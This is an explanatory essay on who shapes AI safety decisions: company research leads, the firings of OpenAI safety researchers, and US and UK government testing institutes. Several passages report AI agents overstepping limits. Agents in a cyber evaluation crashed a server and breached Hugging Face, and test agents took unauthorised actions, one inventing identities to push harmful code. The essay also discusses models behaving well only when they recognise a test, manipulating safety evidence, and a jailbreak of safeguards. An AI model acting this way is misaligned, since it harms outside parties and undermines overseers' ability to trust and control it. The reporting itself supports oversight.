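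Their other example is OpenAI in 2023. Its directors fired Altman, apparently in part over safety, and Fried and Reiter write that 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors gave way, even though no one had used a kill switch against them. Most of them lost their seats, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies. Anthropic's trustees would face the same danger if the staff sided with the founders, whatever the trust agreement allowed.

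Fried and Reiter expect trustees who know that shareholders can remove them to avoid reckless decisions, which would make those trustees safer for investors to accept. They doubt that a supermajority would use the switch if humanity really were in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention. This is persuasive for an obvious emergency, but less so when the trustees think a model has a small chance of causing a catastrophe and the founders and most investors think the tests are too pessimistic. Shareholders could then remove the trustees in good faith, and nobody would know for some time who was right. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes it more likely that trustees will do too little.

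Investors accepted the structure, since Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering. It is less clear whether the kill switch influenced them much. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that investment managers had called him for months before the offering to ask about the company's strategy, and that few of their questions were about its governance.

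## Research leads inside companies: from test results to decisions

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee judge a model mainly from documents written by teams that research leads direct. Few research leads can stop a release, but they can shape the decision long before a director hears about it, because they choose the tests, help word the thresholds and decide how to describe an unclear result.

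### Five job titles

A chief scientist directs all of a company's research, including the work that makes models more capable, and so has to produce a competitive model even while worrying about the race to build them. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also raised concerns about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article.

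OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, has a narrower job. The research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Jain also publicly explained why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less clear who Jain reports to, but it is probably research management, since OpenAI moved safety back into research in July 2026 and Mia Glaese is vice president of research and safety.

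A head of preparedness works on catastrophic risks. When OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, it wanted someone to build capability tests, work out how harm could occur, coordinate safeguards and make sure the test results informed launch decisions. Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026 but now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

An alignment lead studies whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic promises this kind of work in version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company will assess Claude's behaviour systematically, examine the model's internal workings, and have people try to fool its auditing methods. The results can count heavily against a launch, but an alignment lead normally advises on that decision rather than making it.

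Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had more formal authority. In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to appoint one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer oversaw the policy, proposed policy changes to the board and received anonymous reports of breaches from staff. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024, so one person helped direct the company's science and enforced its safety rules. Holding both roles gave the officer the standing to be heard, but also a stake in the models.

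Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the chief science officer is one of the people who can veto big advances in capability under the new version. He also points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

### One finding, from the test to the government

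Anthropic has published enough to show how research leads handle one question, which is whether its models can automate AI research.

Someone first has to choose what to test. Anthropic is concerned about AI that could greatly speed up work in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it tests for this only in AI research. It says that current models are well suited to this field, that progress there is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats. This seems reasonable, though a model unusually good at robotics would get less attention.

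Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed also requires judgement. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose developers normally triple the computing power they use each year and also triple what they get out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Progress would have doubled in speed if they made two years' worth of gains, or 81-fold, in one year.

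The answer depends heavily on how large a gain a normal year brings. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a 40-fold gain is worth about 1.7 normal years, which falls short of the threshold. If a normal year brings a sixfold gain, it is worth slightly more than two, which crosses the threshold. Once AI does part of the research, nobody can observe how large the gain would have been without it, so a research lead has to estimate it.

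Test results can be just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle an unclear result, because staff can do the extra safety work without first having to settle whether the model crossed the threshold.

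OpenAI handled an unclear signal worse that summer. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The responders had seen odd behaviour that could have been a nuisance or a warning, but they had no failing score to act on. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, before the breach of Hugging Face.

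The next step is to combine the results in a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is "very unlikely". It offers four lines of evidence. Taken individually, two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. The report lists one possible shared flaw among its limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, several lines of evidence could be unreliable at once.

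Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. A model may well spot gaps that tired colleagues miss, but Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could one day manipulate the evidence about their safety. Research leads therefore have to decide how much weight to give a review by the kind of system they are assessing.

Research leads then have to brief executives, who may understand a warning and still reject it. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which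 flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This result probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because engineers who already know what went wrong can build monitors to catch it. It still suggests that the better monitoring the two employees wanted would have been useful.

Research leads may also help explain results to governments, but the company decides what to include. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons and to give policymakers ideas for detecting them early. Someone has to judge how much of this to disclose, because a description precise enough to help a health agency might also help an attacker.

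### Influence that organisation charts miss

Research leads decide which questions their teams study, and therefore what evidence the company will have when it decides whether to release a model. If nobody has spent a year learning to detect deception in a model, the chief executive cannot get a reliable answer about it in the week before a launch.

A research lead's standing among colleagues matters too. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who later joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the summer of 2026 Balesni posted a proposal on the subject, drafted by an outside researcher, in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August he and colleagues had written their own version, which he discussed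 with a board member and a senior executive. He had no authority over the design of OpenAI's models, but he could raise the question with people who did.

Senior staff can also limit what others find out. Glaese wanted to prevent METR, a nonprofit evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach, from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak objected that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

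All this influence depends on having people and computing power, which management can take away.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips.

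Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. OpenAI had publicly promised the team resources, and Leike's co-leader, Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, but the team still lacked compute because other executives controlled the chips. Sutskever had also backed the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier, which presumably weakened his position.

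OpenAI's heads of preparedness did not stay in the job long either. The company reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI then spread the preparedness work across several teams and moved governance of that work to the Safety Advisory Group.

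Scandinaro had the job for about five months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denies this, but neither side disputes that separate leads now handle biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web argues, fairly, that the change puts risk assessors beside the engineers, and that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development in August, after the reported change. But Jain may now be the only person whose main job is to assess all these risks together. Frequent changes do damage even when each one makes sense, because a new lead needs time to learn which scores to trust and to earn enough respect to contradict an executive.

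### Departures in 2026

OpenAI lost several other people with safety or ethics roles in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had already broken up the seven-person team that promoted its mission and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". By mid-August Achiam had left, as had Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, whose exit Tom's Guide covered in *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Twelve OpenAI executives left that year by Business Insider's count, including the heads of commercial departments, so these exits do not by themselves show a protest.

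Two Anthropic researchers explained why they left. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, reportedly about two months before his shares were due to vest, and warned that companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). His willingness to give up money is some evidence that he was sincere, but not necessarily that his forecast is right.

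Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He wants companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. A research lead can improve a test or a safeguard, but can do very little about the competition Benton describes.

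### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. None headed a department, but all three had urged the company, publicly or privately, to be more careful.

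After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators questioned the three, among others, and asked to see messages on their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing on company secrets. Some of the three had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak had a work-related reason to talk to him. Greenblatt denies being the source.

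Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of their safety work.

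OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had made public, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and had supported the researchers' work. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

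OpenAI has not explained what the further breach was. It may have good reasons. Companies usually keep personnel matters private, and almost any company would fire someone who leaked its model designs. But OpenAI's public statements don't fit well with what the three say their managers told them. Wang says the reason was her email access, but the spokeswoman said that was not the problem. Korbak says the only reason he received was communication with METR, which OpenAI did not link to the firings when it described the misconduct to Fortune.

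It would help to know how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. Retaliation would look more likely if some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look stronger if the three had done something nobody else had.

The three sent a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees and published it on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. The three had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR,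 but METR was part of OpenAI's November access agreement.

The effect on colleagues may last longer. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects the firings to discourage people from speaking up, whatever the reason for the firings. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is hardly neutral, but the fear is plausible as long as staff do not know what is allowed. The letter therefore also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect OpenAI's secrets as well, because employees would know which messages not to send.

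### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Also on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that companies are building ever more capable systems that they do not know how to control, and that any level of catastrophic risk is unacceptable. Many people who stay agree that the danger is serious, and the disagreement is mostly about what one person can do. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a call for slower AI development, and she guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of staff at the frontier companies.

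Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. People who stay at the companies can point to Astra's delay and to the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. These are real effects, but Astra's delay lasted only weeks. Better safeguards can also remove a reason to delay a launch, so safety staff may be making each model safer while helping the next one arrive sooner.

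He also rejects the argument that a careful company must keep up with China or with less careful rivals. Anthropic makes that argument in its policy, warning that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened. The argument is about companies pausing, and one researcher's resignation does not pause Anthropic. It would apply if hundreds resigned together, which is presumably what Bengio hopes for.

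Bengio does not expect governments to regulate in time, which seems to support the other side's argument more than his own. If no regulator will stop a dangerous release, it matters more that someone inside the company understands the test results and will object. People outside can campaign for laws, but by Bengio's account those laws will come too late.

He argues that there is better work to do elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting for his own organisation, though he discloses this. He concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. Outside assessors are now getting some of the same access, which makes Benton's move to METR more attractive than it would have been a few years ago. But assessors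 still need someone inside the company who can explain the logs and argue for wider access, as Korbak did.

The hardest part to answer may be Bengio's statement that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Staff who own valuable shares and work on interesting problems have strong reasons to overrate their influence. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign, such as management refusing to monitor a dangerous test, then telling a friend outside the company what they decided.

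Some who stay also worry that less careful people would replace them. This is a strong reason to stay for someone like Jain, whose successor would inherit real influence over releases, but a weaker one for a researcher whose results never reach decision-makers or whose work mostly helps the company ship sooner. Bengio's advice therefore seems right for some safety staff and wrong for others. The dismissals in October made staying less attractive for both groups.

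## Research leads in government testing institutes

A company's research leads depend on its management for jobs, computing power and access to models. Governments employ their own scientists so that ministers do not have to rely on a company's account of its own model. But these scientists need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and they work for politicians who can redirect or remove them.

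### Hiring people who can test a frontier model

Few civil servants know how to find the limits of a model's abilities, or how to tell whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. Most people with these skills work for frontier companies or universities. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an institute to employ some of them. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has recruited leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, once worked for the American institute.

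Both institutes can offer researchers unusual access to AI models, though not shares in a fast-growing company. Their researchers may study rival companies' models side by side, sometimes before release and with the safeguards removed. The British institute also has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

Money still limits hiring, especially in America. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If each researcher cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, the US budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for running tests.

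The director of a government testing institute negotiates with companies, hires staff and answers to ministers, so knowing how government works may matter more than having trained a model. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the British institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior government post and that Adam Beaumont of GCHQ replaced him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor is Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped establish the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

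A chief scientist directs the research and judges whether a test supports the conclusion staff want to draw from it. Geoffrey Irving has this job in Britain. He and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

In mid-2026 Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She could explain the institute's test results directly to the prime minister, but she was also partly responsible for the work that produced them.

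The equivalent American advisers have had less technical backgrounds. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who held the main White House AI posts until early 2026, came from technology investing. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that in October President Trump gave the job of AI czar to Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An adviser with Clayton's background relies heavily on the institute's scientists, or on whoever summarises their work.

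### The American and British institutes compared

The American institute was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

| | CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
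|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, with no law of its own | A government research body with no law of its own |
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Staff | Few | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Pay | Limited by the budget, with no company shares | Limited by the budget, with no company shares |
| Testing record | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by October 2025 |
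| Access | Voluntary agreements with five American companies | Voluntary, and less secure since September 2026 |
| Senior posts | An acting director who also runs NIST | A full-time director, a chief scientist, a research director and a chief technology officer |

No researcher from a frontier company has directed either institute for more than a few days. The institutes differ more in the posts below the director, where Britain's institute has kept well-known scientists and CAISI has lost staff.

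No law established either institute, so both are easy to reshape. In a 2025 letter published by UK Parliament, the British technology secretary wrote that he had instructed the British institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. The next year the government abolished his department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reports that dealings with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute's scientific work apparently survived intact, but no law would have protected it if ministers had wanted to change it.

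### From an access agreement to a fix

Testing starts with a contract or memorandum. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with the American institute in 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Google DeepMind had worked with the British institute since 2023, and *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a broader agreement that also covers shared data, joint research and joint publications.

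The company then gives testers the model, often with reduced or no safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. As in OpenAI's own tests, testers use this version to find out what the model can do, and they separately attack the guarded version to see how well its safeguards hold. If the model can plan a serious cyberattack but almost always refuses, the company has to keep the refusals working, while a model that cannot plan one needs much less protection.

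The testers then tell the company what they found. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages, including versions it had not made public, along with internal security information. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the testers looked for ways around early safeguards and that Anthropic changed its defences in response. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the cooperation as fruitful, but it also conceded that outsiders had found things worth fixing.

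The British government says such changes are common. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister credits the institute's findings with "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". It is difficult to check how often this happens. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

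The institutes also share their findings with the rest of government. In the United States, CAISI does this through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts it convenes from several agencies. Taskforce members may also take part in the tests. The British institute briefs policymakers at home and in allied governments.

Neither institute could have stopped a release in the 2025 case or any other. The same minister, Narayan (2025), said in an earlier answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that British testing happens "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch. If OpenAI had the unfavourable results on unauthorised attacks by then, it released the model anyway.

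In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of relying on voluntary testing, but less clearly one of the testers, because the government had not disclosed whether they saw that version of Grok.

### Who could stop Fable 5?

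Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That day it also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets the model to give many kinds of help it is supposed to refuse.

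Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same and that such a narrow finding did not justify a recall.

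Anthropic changed the safeguard anyway. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later, the government lifted the export controls on both models.

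Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought better of the original safeguards than did the officials who had recalled the model. CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by then, so outsiders have only the company's account of what the testers concluded.

CAISI had no power to prevent the launch or order the recall. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the order under a 2018 law on exports of sensitive technology, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who also oversees CAISI, signed it. He could in principle turn a serious warning from CAISI's scientists into an order within days. But he does not need their agreement to act, and the letter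 gave Anthropic no specific technical reason.

The government can also influence a release by making a request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised this approach in a post quoted by CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, warning of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company and its critics in Congress are closer on this point than the quarrel over Fable might suggest.

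### Britain loses its early look

In the summer of 2026 the British institute ran cyber tests with internet access on and the companies' cyber safeguards off. Ticong reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In one case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, which the maintainer rejected.

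Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring. The test also exposed a weakness in the institute's methods, since testers who give an unguarded model internet access need to prepare for it to misuse that access.

Weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although similar American organisations had access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold new models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

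The timing makes Anthropic's decision look like a reaction to an embarrassing report, but Anthropic has not explained it publicly. Only selected American organisations may use Mythos 5.1, but the same was true of Mythos 5 after the government's review, and the institute still tested it. OpenAI reportedly changed its mind too, only weeks after letting the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which suggests a shared cause. Pressure from Washington could explain both decisions, and after the June order any American company would think carefully about showing a powerful model even to friendly foreigners.

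The British institute has more money and more senior scientists than its American counterpart but less access to models before release. Like any customer, it can test a model after release, but by then people are already using it and a flaw is harder to fix quietly.

### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of classified testing before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Companies can decline, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that they could apparently also release a model while the government still had concerns. Few companies would do that without careful thought after the recall of Fable 5.

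The order gives most of the work to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the tests and decide which models are powerful enough to need them. The Commerce Department is only consulted. The Brennan Center doubts this arrangement can work, because the cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and the Treasury knows banking security better than AI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

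A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The halt was meant to be temporary, but in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research.

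Before June, CAISI could share its findings with the company, other agencies and, when it chose to publish, everyone else. Its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, warned businesses about security flaws in models they may have been planning to install. The public, independent researchers and most of Congress have now lost this source of information.

Companies may also hear less. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted that under the order the NSA's director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. An intelligence agency may have good reasons to withhold information about a flaw, such as protecting the method used to find it, but a company can't repair a safeguard without knowing what is wrong with it.

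Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack could help the next attacker. But the institute could publish which risks it tested, how the model scored and whether the company fixed the problems, while leaving out the working methods. Budd, who supports a role for the NSA, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Congress asked more questions in August.

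British legislators have also had trouble getting to meet their country's testing institute. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July and had received no proposed date until that week. The date offered fell in a parliamentary recess. This looks more like poor organisation than concealment, and the institute still publishes research, including the awkward results on Mythos 5.

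### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher formerly of OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days. The department, however, told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and thanked him for his willingness to serve.

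According to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House found out that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration at the time because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Post's account explains the sudden reversal better than the department's does. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic, so the department may have known about his work there and failed to check whether the White House would object.

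His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. He had not built frontier models. Under Fall, CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and then lost permission to publish.

Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had introduced him in April simply as the next director. No public explanation links his departure to the order or the halt in publication.

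Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It had not named one by 8 November, and no appointment had been reported by early December. Raman is a former dean of engineering, so the centre is led by a scientist, but he also runs NIST, a much larger agency.

Control has moved towards the White House. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

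Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen, because decision-makers may hear from the scientists sooner, but one of the scientists' new managers is among the officials who reportedly told them to stop publishing.

### Should governments hire from the companies they test?

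A government that refused to hire from frontier companies would exclude many of the people who know how to test those companies' products. Former employees know which results a company tends to overstate, which internal documents to ask for and how a model can look safer in a test than it is. They can also argue with the company's engineers as equals.

The obvious danger is capture, in which an institute starts to see risks the way the industry does. A tester may still own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to go back. The British institute is the best place to look for capture because so many of its leaders came from companies. Its record is fairly reassuring, since it reported unflattering results about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

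Government testing institutes' dependence on AI companies for access to models may be a bigger problem than their staff's friendships with former colleagues at those companies. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, wherever the institute's staff used to work. A legal right to test would remove that pressure, which would remain even if institutes hired only academics.

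Governments can handle personal conflicts of interest with ordinary rules. They can require recruits to sell their shares, stay away from their former employer's models for a time and wait before returning to industry. Recusal would have been awkward for Burns, because a director who could not work on Anthropic's models would have missed some of the most important tests, though a deputy could have handled them. But no recusal rule would have resolved the reported objection to Burns, which concerned a company the White House was fighting.

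His removal probably did damage beyond the loss of one director. Researchers considering a move from a company to government now know they could lose the new job within days if their old employer falls out of favour. Those with the most recent experience of frontier models are most at risk. Officials who remain may also hesitate to report good news about a company the president dislikes, or bad news about one he favours.

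A law could help by giving the director a fixed term and the institute a duty to publish. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for making CAISI a permanent part of NIST. By early December, three stronger bills were before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the draft SAFE AI Act the toughest. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

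For now the administration relies more on private auditors. Its Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A company can replace these auditors or limit what they see, so they are a poor substitute for testers with a legal right of entry. If government testers had that right and releases depended on their findings, companies and politicians would also have much more reason to care who gets the job.

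## Expert committees that advise governments

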